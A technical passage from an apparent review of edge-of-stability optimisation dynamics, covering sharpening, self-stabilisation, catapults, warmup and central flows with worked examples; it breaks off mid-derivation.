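Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trace the curvature to particular examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step. These images formed pairs of groups that share a strong feature but have different labels. For instance, many pictures of planes have a blue sky, but so do some pictures of other things. A step that strengthens the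 association between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images with blue skies, and the next step does the reverse.

Early in training, the network finds a balance between the two groups, then amplifies the features that help reduce the loss, including the sky. The same small change in how later layers use the sky now moves the outputs further than before, so the loss curves more steeply in that direction. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove a version of this for gradient flow on a two-layer linear network, using data in which a few examples carry a feature of large strength s. The sharpness starts between s and 3s, drops quickly while the network learns to discount the feature, and then climbs to at least ⅝‖β‖s, where β is the vector of true coefficients on the ordinary features. The theorem requires ‖β‖ to be above 4.8, which makes this lower bound greater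 than 3s, so the sharpness ends higher than it began.

The existence of such groups is weak evidence for the explanation, because picking the images whose loss changes most will turn up those most sensitive to the sharpest direction, and any network at the edge of stability has some. Rosenfeld and Risteski found similar groups even when fitting a polynomial at evenly spaced points, where the data contain no outliers in the usual sense. They ran a better test with a plain sky-coloured image. The ResNet's internal response to it grew rapidly, its predicted class then swung back and forth, and the response slowly shrank, as they had expected. In a VGG network trained with a very small learning rate, which never began to oscillate, the response to such features kept growing. Rosenfeld and Risteski do not claim a complete explanation.

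Sharpness can also rise without the outputs becoming more sensitive, because it depends on the curvature of the loss function too. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, curves most at zero margin, where the classifier is undecided. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that in one very small classifier, with a suitable starting point, the margins move towards zero and the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η.

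### What the learning rate contributes

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied the climb in sharpness at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ up to the point where training diverged. They trained a two-layer tanh network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, in batches of 4,096, for 200,000 steps per run. They used ten optimisers, including plain gradient descent and several kinds of momentum, and rescaled each learning rate by the factor by which the optimiser multiplies a steady gradient.

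After this rescaling, the sharpness curves of the different optimisers nearly coincided until each reached its own edge of stability. The shared curve differed in shape between architectures. Lee and Lee conclude that the tendency to sharpen is a property of the model and the task, while the optimiser and the learning rate determine the level at which sharpening stops. If the ceiling is below the initial sharpness, the sharpness falls and settles at a lower value.

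At the lowest learning rates, the final sharpness fell as η increased. Lee and Lee treat this as a separate "softening" regime, but it may only reflect the fixed number of steps. At η = 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps cover only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time, so the run ends during the early dip in sharpness. The experiment shows what the climb depends on, but not why the shared curve rises.

### Litman's edge coupling

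Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an argument that does not depend on the architecture or the data. It requires only that the loss have continuous second derivatives and a lower bound. For two points x and y in weight space, Litman defines the edge coupling

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

The "edge" in the name is the segment joining two successive iterates. Setting the gradient with respect to x to zero gives ∇L(x) = (x − y)/η, or y = x − η∇L(x), so y is one gradient descent step from x. If the gradient with respect to y is also zero, a step from y leads back to x. Then x and y are either the same stationary point or the two points of a period-two orbit.

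Now write d_k = w_{k+1} − w_k for the k-th step. Keep y at w_{k+1} and slide x along the step from w_k to w_{k+1}. The coupling has zero slope at the start of the slide, so a Taylor expansion leaves only a second-order term, which contains the curvature of the loss along the step. Rearranging gives

L(w_{k+1}) − L(w_k) = −½‖d_k‖² (2/η − r_k)

Here r_k is the average curvature in the direction of the step, weighted more heavily towards the start. This is the descent lemma with the upper bound ℓ replaced by r_k, which turns the inequality into an equality. The loss falls if r_k is below 2/η and rises if it is above.

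Adding up K steps cancels all the intermediate losses. With E_K for the sum of the squared step lengths ‖d_k‖², dividing by E_K gives

Σ‖d_k‖² r_k / E_K = 2/η − 2(L(w_0) − L(w_K)) / E_K

The left side is the average curvature along the steps, with each step weighted by its squared length. If E_K keeps growing while the loss stays bounded, this average must approach 2/η. Litman checked this on a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates, and in each run the average converged to 2/η.

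The identity does not prove that training must approach 2/η from any starting point, as Litman argues it does, because it also holds when training stays well below 2/η. Take the quadratic ½Sx² with S = 5 and η = 0.1, starting at x = 1. Each step halves x, so the sum of the squared steps, E_K, is ⅓, and the loss falls by 2.5. The right side of the identity is then 20 − 5/(⅓) = 5, which is the curvature of the quadratic. On a path close to gradient flow, E_K is roughly η times the loss drop, so the two terms on the right nearly cancel.

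The average can approach the ceiling only if E_K becomes large compared with the loss drop. But if every r_k stayed at least some fixed δ > 0 below 2/η, E_K could never exceed twice the loss drop divided by δ. So either the squared step lengths have a finite sum, or the curvature along the steps comes arbitrarily close to 2/η or exceeds it. The identity does not determine which of these happens, so we still need a reason for the sharpness to rise.

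The identity also concerns the curvature along the step, which can be much lower than the sharpness. Litman proves that r_k equals the curvature in the step's direction at some point along the step. The sharpness at that point must be at least r_k, but the identity sets no upper bound on it. In the valley example with η = 0.1, a run that starts at (0, −1) and stays exactly on the floor has a curvature of 0.5 along every step. The loss drops by 1 and the squared steps sum to about 0.1026, so the right side of the identity is about 20 − 19.5 = 0.5, which matches that curvature. The sharpness still rises from 19 to 21, passing the ceiling of 20.

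The two curvatures approach each other when the weights oscillate along the top eigenvector. In Litman's experiments, the distance between w_k and w_{k+2} was more than one step length before training reached the edge of stability, and fell to about 0.15 of a step length once it did. Another of Litman's bounds implies that, at a ratio of 0.15, the average curvature along the step is within 7.5% of 2/η. The identity is therefore most informative about training that has already reached the edge. Later work uses the edge coupling to derive continuous models of that regime.

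### When the ceiling is never reached

Whether the constraint matters for a run depends mainly on how high the sharpness would rise under gradient flow. If the learning rate is small enough that this peak is below 2/η, the constraint is inactive. For the two-weight network started at a = b = 0.1, the peak is 2, so any η below 1 is small enough. For a standard image classifier, the required learning rate can be impractically small, as with the VGG network described earlier.

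If the loss is nearly quadratic, its Hessian hardly changes, so α is close to zero and the sharpness stays near its initial value. Very wide networks can behave this way. Under the neural tangent kernel parameterisation, a particular scaling of the weights, the Hessian does not change during training in the limit of infinite width. Cohen and colleagues tested widths from 32 to 1,024 with cross-entropy loss and found less sharpening in the wider networks. Yoo and colleagues found no clear trend with width for squared loss, so a large but finite width does not guarantee little sharpening.

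Easy tasks, small training sets and shallow networks can also leave the constraint inactive.

The constraint can become inactive later in a run, as it does when sharpness drops late in training under cross-entropy. This drop occurs because the curvature of the loss function with respect to the network's outputs falls as the margins grow. Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ was still rising at the time. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports another departure from the usual pattern. In networks trained on inputs altered to increase the loss, sharpness rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend.

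If the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, the constrained problem reduces to minimising L, and a small change in the learning rate does not affect the solution.

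## What pushes sharpness back down once it passes the ceiling?

A quadratic approximation of the loss cannot explain why real training runs recover after the sharpness crosses 2/η. Damian and colleagues explained the recovery by including the cubic term of the Taylor expansion.

### The third-order term

Let w̄ be a point on the floor of the valley, and suppose that the current weights are at w̄ + xu, a distance x up the wall. Gradient descent uses the gradient at the displaced point, which is

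∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + terms of order x³

The second term is the Hessian multiplied by xu. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and equals ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature along u, with u held fixed. The direction u turns as the weights move, but its turning doesn't change uᵀHu to first order. Because u has length one, any small change du is perpendicular to it, and the resulting change in uᵀHu is 2S u·du = 0. So the gradient of uᵀHu is ∇S, provided that the top eigenvalue is unique.

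A gradient descent step is −η times this gradient, so it has three parts: the usual step −η∇L(w̄), a jump −ηSxu across the valley, and −½ηx²∇S. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the third part is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with learning rate ½ηx². Because x changes sign at every step, the jump across the valley reverses each time, and successive jumps nearly cancel. The third part depends on x², so it points the same way on both walls of the valley and accumulates.

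In the worked example L(x, y) = ½(20 + y)x² − 0.5y + 0.25y², the valley is wider where y is smaller. At a fixed distance x from the floor, the wall is lower where the valley is wider, so the downhill direction on the wall points partly towards the wide end, against the slope of the floor. Near y = 0, the floor pulls y upwards with strength 0.5 and the wall pulls it downwards with strength ½x². The downward pull is only 0.005 at x = 0.1, equals the upward pull at x = 1, and is four times as strong as the upward pull at x = 2.

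### A cycle in four stages

Now let y stand for the sharpness minus 2/η and let β = ‖∇S‖², with α = −∇L·∇S as before. Along u, a step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, which equals −(1 + ηy). The change in sharpness is ∇S times the step. The ordinary part of the step contributes ηα, and the third-order part contributes −½ηβx². Together these give the reduced system:

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

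Damian and colleagues divide its behaviour into four stages. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step (progressive sharpening). Once y is positive, the size of x grows at every step, and it grows faster as y increases (blowup). When x² exceeds 2α/β, the downward pull on the sharpness is stronger than the upward push, and y starts to fall (self-stabilisation). The oscillation keeps growing while y is positive, so the pull strengthens until it brings the sharpness below 2/η. Then y is negative and x shrinks (return to stability). Eventually x is too small to hold the sharpness down, and the cycle starts again.

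The system has a balance point at y = 0 and |x| = δ, where δ = √(2α/β). There the weights alternate between two points on opposite walls, and the sharpness stays constant. The amplitude δ is larger when training pushes the sharpness up harder, and smaller when the sharpness changes quickly with the weights. If β is zero, as on a quadratic, there is no restoring force and so no balance point.

Near the ceiling, |x| and y change only slightly per step, so a pair of differential equations approximates them well. With time measured in units of 1/η steps,

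dX/dt = XY and dY/dt = α − ½βX²

where X stands for |x| and Y for y. This is a feedback of the predator–prey kind. The oscillation is the predator, which multiplies while there is excess sharpness to feed on and dies back once it has used it up. Damian and colleagues note that a change of variables turns the equations into the Lotka–Volterra model of ecology. In the variables used here there is one visible difference from the textbook model, in which prey multiply in proportion to their number. Progressive sharpening adds to Y at the constant rate α.

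As in the ecological model, a certain quantity never changes along a solution. With z = βX²/(2α), it is

z − ln z − 1 + Y²/α

It is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else, and X and Y circle the balance point forever on a closed curve determined by their starting values. A run that reaches the ceiling with a very small oscillation has a large −ln z, so it follows a large curve. Because the dependence is logarithmic, the curve grows only slowly as the initial oscillation shrinks. If X starts at a tenth of δ when Y = 0, the excess sharpness peaks at about 1.9√α. If X starts a million times smaller than that, the peak is about 5.6√α.

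### Gradient descent on the worked example

For the example loss and η = 0.1, gradient descent is exactly

x(t+1) = −(1 + 0.1y(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1(0.5 − ½x(t)²) − 0.05y(t)

Here y is the second weight, and the curvature across the valley is 20 + y, so y is again the excess over the ceiling. This is the reduced system with α = 0.5 and β = 1, plus the term −0.05y, which is there because the floor of the valley flattens out towards y = 1. A run from (0.1, 0) goes as follows:

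| Step | Size of x | y | Loss | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | sharpness at the ceiling |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 | oscillation growing |
| 34 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 2.58 | sharpness at its peak |
| 55 | 1.55 | −0.02 | 23.90 | oscillation at its peak |
| 66 | 1.14 | −0.42 | 12.95 | sharpness at its lowest |
| 84 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 5.34 | oscillation at its smallest since the peak |
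| 100 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 8.05 | second, lower peak in sharpness |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 10 | alternating between two points |

The run moves toward the unconstrained minimum at (0, 1) and gets about three quarters of the way there before the oscillation turns it back. It could not have stayed at that minimum, because the sharpness there is above the ceiling. It ends up alternating between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), one on each side of the constrained minimum at the origin. Substituting either point into the update gives the other exactly, so this is a period-two orbit. Its amplitude matches the predicted value of √(2 × 0.5/1) = 1.

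The loss is 10 at both points and 0 at their midpoint, and the sharpness is about 20.05 at the points and exactly 20 at the midpoint. The average position of the weights has settled on the solution of the constrained problem, even though the loss rose from 0.1 to nearly 24 before levelling off at 10, a hundred times its starting value. Someone who looked only at the loss curve might conclude that training had failed.

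The run settles because small deviations from |x| = 1, y = 0 spiral inwards. If |x| = 1 + p and y = q, then to first order each step takes p to p + 0.1q and q to 0.95q − 0.1p. This map has determinant 0.96 and complex eigenvalues of size √0.96 ≈ 0.98, so the deviations shrink by about 2% per step and go round once every 63 steps or so.

The shrinkage comes from the −0.05y term. Without the 0.25y² in the loss, the determinant would be 1.01, and deviations would grow by about 0.5% per step. So discrete steps add a slow outward drift to the closed curves of the differential equations. The drift also depends on the learning rate. On the unaltered loss, the two-point orbit attracts nearby runs only for η between about 0.095 and 0.119. Above that range, the point of balance still exists, but small deviations from it grow.

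### Whether the cycles die out

In networks, the cycles usually shrink while a single eigenvalue is at the ceiling. The conserved quantity, called the energy, cannot explain this, because its conservation would keep the cycles the same size. Berthier calculated how the energy slowly changes for the loss ½(y + ζx)x² with a weak slope added in both directions, where ζ measures how fast the curvature changes across the valley. The energy falls if ζ² is above 2/9. If ζ² is below 2/9, the energy rises and then levels off at a high value. So an asymmetry between the valley's two walls can damp the cycles even if its floor doesn't flatten out. Berthier does not establish which feature of neural networks causes the damping seen in them.

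When a second eigenvalue reaches the ceiling, the fluctuations grow and then persist. Berthier shows this in a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on part of CIFAR-10, and explains it by extending the reduced system to several eigenvalues. With two eigenvalues, the oscillation is a vector a with two components, and the excess sharpness is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with three independent entries. For the oscillation to be steady, the products of a's components would have to balance the upward push on all three entries at once, and in general no such a exists. The oscillation therefore has to keep changing so that the pushes balance on average over time.

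The feedback also needs an existing oscillation to amplify. In the stable region, the oscillation decays exponentially, so there may be almost none left by the time the sharpness reaches the ceiling. In the worked example, if x is one millionth at that point, it needs at least 145 steps to grow to 1, because it never grows by more than 10% per step. The delay is harmless on that loss because the floor stops falling at y = 1. On Berthier's loss, the sharpness keeps climbing during the delay. With η = 0.3, gradient descent left the stable region for a long stretch, and the eventual correction was so large that the run diverged. A slight slope across the valley prevented this by keeping x away from zero. Berthier conjectures that such a disturbance is necessary in general, and that numerical error can provide it.

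*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) includes the seed in a continuous model that tracks the oscillation's centre, its direction, and its half-length x, which follows dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends. The equations allow the sharpness S to exceed 2/η, but the feedback then pulls it back to 2/η. The model reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness and the damped oscillation after it. A larger initial x makes the correction start sooner, and Marion suggests raising the base level of the oscillation in this way to remedy the loss spikes that occur when training first reaches the edge of stability.

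### The coupling theorem

The derivation above expands the loss around one fixed point. It also assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u, and that the loss has no curvature in the directions of ∇L and ∇S. The main theorem of Damian and colleagues avoids these simplifications. It compares the weights w(t) with the constrained path w†(t), which projected gradient descent onto their set M produces, and expands the loss around the current point of that path. Time is measured from when the projection of the weights onto M first has a sharpness of 2/η.

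As α, β and δ now vary along the path, the prediction for the excess sharpness becomes a sum over all earlier steps:

y(t+1) = η Σ β(s→t) · ½(δ(s)² − x(s)²), with s running from 0 to t

The coefficient β(s→t) measures how much a push along ∇S at step s still affects the sharpness after step t. Curvature in the other directions makes this effect shrink as more steps pass. In the worked example, β(s→t) is 0.95 to the power t − s, and the formula reproduces gradient descent exactly for a run that starts at the ceiling.

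The theorem assumes the following, where ε = η√α is small:

- The coefficient α is positive all along the constrained path, and the angle between −∇L and ∇S stays clearly below 90 degrees.
- Only one eigenvalue is unstable. The second stays below c/η for some fixed c less than 2.
- The third derivatives of the loss are bounded by some ρ, and they change at a rate of at most order ηρ². The part of ∇S perpendicular to u is comparable in size to ρ.
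- In directions perpendicular to u, the relevant second and third derivatives are smaller than their largest possible values by a factor of order ε. So is any negative curvature.
- The predicted oscillation never falls below a fixed fraction of δ.

For a number of steps of order 1/ε, the theorem then gives

L(w) = L(w†) + x²/η, with an error of order εδ²/η

S(w) = 2/η + y + (∇S·u)x, with an error of order ε²/η

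w = w† + v, with an error of order εδ

where v is the predicted displacement, and x and y are its components along u and the perpendicular part of ∇S. In the worked example, the first line puts the loss on the final orbit at 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, which is the exact value.

The last assumption is more restrictive than it may look, because it excludes the large cycles that begin from a very small x. In practice, these cycles are also the hardest to predict. Damian and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic once a run became unstable, because rounding errors matter when x is small.

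The number of steps is a more basic limitation. Near the balance point, one cycle takes about 2π/(η√(2α)) steps, or roughly 4.4/ε, so the theorem covers a number of cycles that does not increase as ε gets smaller. The edge of stability can last for most of a training run, and the period covered is too short to prove that training reaches a KKT point. Because the loss falls along the constrained path, the squared length of the projected gradient is at most of order (L(w†(0)) − L*)/(ηT) at some step among the first T, where L* is the minimum of the loss. If T is 1/ε, this bound equals √α (L(w†(0)) − L*), and training for longer does not improve it. Applying the theorem repeatedly would require control over how the errors add up, which is still missing.

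In some of the experiments, especially those with logistic loss, the bound on how fast the third derivatives change failed. Damian and colleagues then kept the full shape of the loss along u. Let F(x) be the difference between the loss at distance x along u and the parabola with curvature 2/η. The balance amplitude is still δ, because the sharpness must still stop changing, but the sharpness at the iterates now settles at

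2/η − F′(δ)/δ + F″(δ)

Suppose gradient descent is oscillating between x = δ and x = −δ, and F is the difference between the loss and a parabola. If the loss rises more slowly than the parabola, with F = −kx⁴ and k > 0, the sharpness at those two points is 8kδ² below the ceiling of 2/η. If the loss rises faster, the sharpness there is above the ceiling. The second case could explain why the sharpness tended to hover slightly above 2/η in the 2021 experiments with cross-entropy.

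Proofs of long-run convergence exist for special losses. *Product-Stability* (2026) gives one for losses of the form l(xy), with gradient descent starting near a minimum slightly sharper than 2/η. The minima of these losses lie along a curve and take every sharpness above some value. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends this type of result to manifolds of minima. Its main tool is the first Lyapunov coefficient, a combination of higher derivatives. When a minimum loses stability, the sign of this coefficient determines whether a two-point orbit that attracts nearby runs forms around it.

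MacDonald and colleagues use a similar argument for their least-squares problems. If the sharpness λ starts slightly above 2/η, the weights approach an oscillation whose size is roughly proportional to √(ηλ − 2), while drifting along the set of solutions towards lower sharpness. The oscillation dies away once λ falls below 2/η.

### Starting above the ceiling

A network can also begin training with a sharpness above 2/η, if its initial weights or its learning rate are large. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a small model of this case two years before the work on self-stabilisation. The model is a linear network with one hidden layer of n units and a single training example, whose input is 1 and whose target is 0. Its output f is the product of two weight vectors divided by √n, and the loss is ½f². Let λ be the sum of the squared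 weights divided by n, which is the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature. Gradient descent then obeys, without any approximation,

f(t+1) = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ(t+1) = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

with f and λ on the right taken at step t. For large n, there are three cases:

- If the initial λ is below 2/η, then f shrinks to zero and λ hardly changes.
- If it is between 2/η and 4/η, then f grows at first. The bracket ηλ − 4 is negative, so λ falls, but only slightly until f² is comparable to n. After that it drops quickly to below 2/η, and f converges to zero.
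- If it is above 4/η, the bracket is positive, so λ and f both grow and the run diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues named the second case the catapult effect. With n = 100, η = 1, λ = 3 and f = 1 at the start, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 41 in four steps. By the fifth step, λ has fallen to 0.71, far below the ceiling of 2, and the loss has dropped to 5.8. The length of the growth phase is proportional to log n, so it is short even in wide networks.

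As in self-stabilisation, the square of the oscillation lowers the curvature. Under gradient flow, however, this model's λ can only fall, so it does not return to the ceiling and there is just one catapult. If α is positive, the sharpness rises again and another catapult follows. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare the edge of stability with one unstable eigenvalue to a series of catapults.

The model recovers from an initial curvature of up to twice the ceiling of 2/η. Networks with ReLU activations recovered from even higher curvature. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using random batches and mean squared error. The largest usable learning rate was about 12/λ, where λ is the initial curvature, so these networks recovered from up to about six times the ceiling. They suspect that ReLU networks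 have an additional way to reduce curvature, but did not identify it.

A large excess is dangerous because the correction comes too late and is then too strong. Suppose a run on the worked example has reached (0.01, 1), where the sharpness is 21, and we raise η to 0.2. The ceiling drops to 10, and x more than triples in size at each of the next few steps. By step 7, x is about −31, which pulls y so strongly that step 8 moves it to −109. There the valley has become a ridge, and the run diverges. With η = 0.1, the same starting point leads to the orbit at (±1, 0).

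How a run ends also depends on the loss function. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a family of two-weight losses whose minima lie on the curve xy = 1 and which differ in how steeply they grow away from those minima. For the slowly growing losses, a run that starts above the ceiling first moves to a flatter region, with a temporary rise in the loss, and its sharpness then climbs back to just under 2/η. For the steeply growing ones, the final sharpness is at most about 1/η, half the ceiling, and one of the paper's runs with a large learning rate showed neither a catapult nor an edge of stability. These results qualify Damian and colleagues' description of self-stabilisation as a general property of gradient descent. The third-order term is present in any smooth loss with a unique top eigenvalue, but it need not determine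 where training ends up.

### Warmup

Most people avoid a large initial excess by using warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero to its target η over the first part of training. In the constrained problem, this lowers the ceiling gradually from infinity to 2/η. Damian and colleagues suggest that warmup works because each small increase in the learning rate puts the sharpness only slightly above the ceiling, and self-stabilisation can correct a small excess without divergence.

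Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested this idea by letting η vary in the reduced system and allowing α to be negative. If α is positive, the sharpness rises until it meets the falling ceiling, then follows the ceiling down through a continuous series of small catapults until warmup ends. If α is negative, the sharpness is already falling, so the ceiling must fall faster to reach it. This produces one or more separate catapults, or none if warmup is slow enough.

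Both patterns appeared in fully connected networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. In one set of runs, the initial sharpness was large, sixteen times the final ceiling set by the target learning rate. With no warmup, the sharpness did not come down in time and training diverged. With 64 steps of warmup, the run crossed the ceiling within the first ten steps, the loss spiked, and the sharpness dropped until training was stable again. With longer warmup, the catapults came later and were smaller.

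This suggests that warmup should help most when a network starts out sharp. Kalra and Barkeshli found this in wide ResNets trained with random batches. Under the standard scaling of the initial weights, which gives a high initial sharpness, longer warmup allowed clearly higher learning rates, particularly with mean squared error. The gain was smaller under a scaling that starts the network in a flat region. They also note that the warmup steps before the sharpness first crosses the ceiling do little to reduce it. Warmup can instead begin at the critical learning rate 2/S, which can be estimated at the start of training by trying step sizes until the loss rises. The estimate takes about ten extra evaluations of the loss, and starting there saved up to half of the warmup steps when the target learning rate was above the critical rate.

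Another explanation doesn't involve instability. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) assumes that the curvature at any point is at most H₀ + H₁(L − L*), where H₀ and H₁ are constants, so the bound falls with the loss. Under this assumption, steps must be small at first but can safely grow later. Gradient descent then provably converges faster with warmup than with a fixed learning rate. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) proves a similar result for a related family of assumptions, and also covers random batches. These proofs fit the case where α is negative, in which the sharpness falls by itself and warmup only has to keep the steps small until it does. When α is positive, the sharpness rises as the loss falls, and only the catapults bring it down.

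## How do the oscillations act as a Lagrange multiplier?

In the worked example with η = 0.1, gradient descent ends up alternating between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its average position is the constrained minimum. Self-stabilisation explains each swing, but its equations become hard to follow, and often chaotic, once several eigenvalues reach the ceiling together. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues instead derived an equation, called the central flow, for the average position alone. In this equation, half the mean square of the oscillation acts as the multiplier μ.

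### The average gradient

Write the weights at step t as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is their average position over nearby steps, u is the top eigenvector at w̄, and x is the displacement along it. By definition x averages to zero. The gradient at the displaced point is, as before,

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Averaging over the oscillation removes the middle term, because x is positive as much as it is negative. The last term stays, because x² is never negative. With σ² for the average of x²,

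average gradient ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S

The average position moves by −η times the average gradient. In continuous time, with one unit of time per step, this gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Projected gradient flow has the same form, with μ where this equation has ½σ². But the Taylor expansion doesn't tell us how large σ² is. Cohen and colleagues determine it from an observation: in real training, the sharpness stops rising when it reaches 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness along the flow changes at the rate

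dS/dt = ∇S·dw/dt = η(α − ½σ²β)

where α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖². Exactly one value of σ² makes this zero:

σ² = 2α/β = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²

Its square root is the balance amplitude δ of the self-stabilisation cycle. Substituting it into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

The bracketed term is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the central flow is projected gradient flow with multiplier μ = ½σ² = α/β.

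When α is negative, the formula would give a negative σ², which is impossible for an average of squares, so σ² is 0 and the flow follows gradient flow away from the ceiling. The KKT conditions formally require μ ≥ 0 and μ(2/η − S) = 0. Gradient descent meets the first because μ = σ²/2 cannot be negative, and the second because the oscillation dies out below the ceiling, which makes μ zero.

At the origin of the worked example, ∇L is (0, −0.5) and ∇S is (0, 1), so α = 0.5 and β = 1. The formula gives σ² = 1 and μ = 0.5. These values match the KKT calculation and the final orbit of gradient descent, where x is 1 or −1 and x² is always 1. Since μ is the rate at which the constrained minimum falls as the ceiling rises, we can calculate this rate from the size of the swings. Raising the ceiling from 20 to 20.01 should lower the minimum by about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the exact decrease is 0.004975.

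### Why the average is right for large cycles too

Before settling, the run in the worked example went through a large cycle in which x² ranged from 0.01 to 2.4. The formula for σ² still gives the correct average if the averaging covers whole cycles. Regis and Chewi show this in the paper that links the central flow to their rod model. Take the equations for one cycle,

dX/dt = XY and dY/dt = α − ½βX²

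where X is the size of the oscillation and Y is the excess sharpness. Over a full cycle Y returns to its starting value, so the right side of the second equation must average to zero, and the average of X² is 2α/β. The first equation says that ln X changes at the rate Y, so Y averages to zero as well. Neither result depends on the size of the cycle.

Gradient descent lowers the sharpness in bursts, when x is large, whereas the central flow applies the same average force continuously. The two differ most just after training reaches the ceiling. In the worked example, σ² jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the flow reaches y = 0. Gradient descent has hardly begun to oscillate by then, so it overshoots the ceiling. Cohen and colleagues saw the same thing in a vision transformer, where gradient descent was at first closer to gradient flow than to the central flow.

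### Several eigenvalues at the ceiling

Now suppose that k eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 2/η. Their eigenvectors span a k-dimensional space, the critical subspace, and the weights can oscillate in any direction within it. Let v be the displacement from the average position, and let Σ be the average of the matrix vvᵀ. This is the covariance matrix of the oscillation, and it gives the mean square displacement in every direction. For two symmetric matrices, let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Then the same averaging as before gives

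dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩)

where the gradient acts on H and treats Σ as a constant. With one critical direction, Σ is σ²uuᵀ and ⟨H, Σ⟩ is σ²uᵀHu, so the equation reduces to the earlier one.

Cohen and colleagues impose three conditions on Σ, which they state using the slack matrix Λ = (2/η)I − H:

- Σ has no negative eigenvalue, because a mean square cannot be negative in any direction.
- Λ has no negative eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue of the Hessian is above the ceiling.
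- ⟨Σ, Λ⟩ = 0, which, given the first two conditions, means that the oscillation lies entirely in the critical subspace.

These are all the KKT conditions for a matrix constraint except the one that requires the total force to be zero. The multiplier is the matrix ½Σ.

Regis and Chewi reach the same conditions from Litman's edge coupling. They write two successive iterates as w̄ + v and w̄ − v, replace the loss by its quadratic approximation around w̄, and allow a general Σ in place of vvᵀ. Half the edge coupling then becomes

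L(w̄) + ½⟨H(w̄) − (2/η)I, Σ⟩

This expression is a Lagrangian, which is the objective plus a multiplier times the amount by which the constraint is exceeded. Regis and Chewi maximise it over every Σ without negative eigenvalues. Below the ceiling, the maximum is at Σ = 0. At the ceiling, any such Σ in the critical subspace attains it. Above the ceiling there is no maximum, because enlarging Σ along the sharpest direction always increases the expression. So the three conditions hold wherever a maximum exists. This explains the form of the flow but does not prove that gradient descent keeps the sharpness at or below the ceiling, because the argument does not show that the weights stay where a maximum exists.

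### The complementarity problem

The three conditions don't determine Σ. The choice Σ = 0 always satisfies them, even when it would take the weights over the ceiling a moment later. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a particle that moves to the right at speed 1 until it hits a wall at w = 1. If the wall pushes back with strength s, then

dw/dt = 1 − s, with s ≥ 0, 1 − w ≥ 0 and s(1 − w) = 0

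While the particle is at the wall, every s ≥ 0 satisfies the last three conditions, but only s = 1 lets the conditions continue to hold. With a smaller s, the particle passes through the wall, and with a larger s, it leaves the wall, where the push must be zero. Engineers use the same mathematics to model solid bodies in contact.

For the central flow, the equivalent step is to require that the critical eigenvalues not rise. Let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular eigenvectors of length one that span the critical subspace, and write Σ as the sum of X_ij u_iu_jᵀ, where X is a k × k matrix. Let G_ij be the gradient of u_iᵀHu_j with the eigenvectors held fixed. Two quantities generalise α and β:

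P_ij = −∇L·G_ij

B(X)_ij = Σ_pq (G_ij·G_pq) X_pq

where Σ_pq denotes a sum over p and q. P describes how gradient flow pushes the critical part of the Hessian upwards, and ½B(X) describes how the oscillation pushes it back down. The critical part changes at the rate η(P − ½B(X)). We then need an X such that

- X has no negative eigenvalue
- ½B(X) − P has no negative eigenvalue
- ⟨X, ½B(X) − P⟩ = 0

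This is a semidefinite complementarity problem. "Semidefinite" means that there are no negative eigenvalues. "Complementarity" refers to the last line, which rules out oscillation in any direction whose curvature is falling. When k is 1, the conditions become σ² ≥ 0, ½βσ² ≥ α and σ²(½βσ² − α) = 0. Their solution is σ² = max(0, 2α/β), as before.

It might seem simpler to choose X so that every critical eigenvalue stays exactly at 2/η. An example with two eigenvalues shows what can go wrong. Let G₁₁ and G₂₂ have length 1 and inner product 0.5, and let G₁₂ be perpendicular to both of them and to ∇L. Suppose that gradient flow pushes the first eigenvalue up at a rate of 1 and the second at 0.2, both in units of η. To hold both still, we would need

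X₁₁ + 0.5X₂₂ = 2 and 0.5X₁₁ + X₂₂ = 0.4

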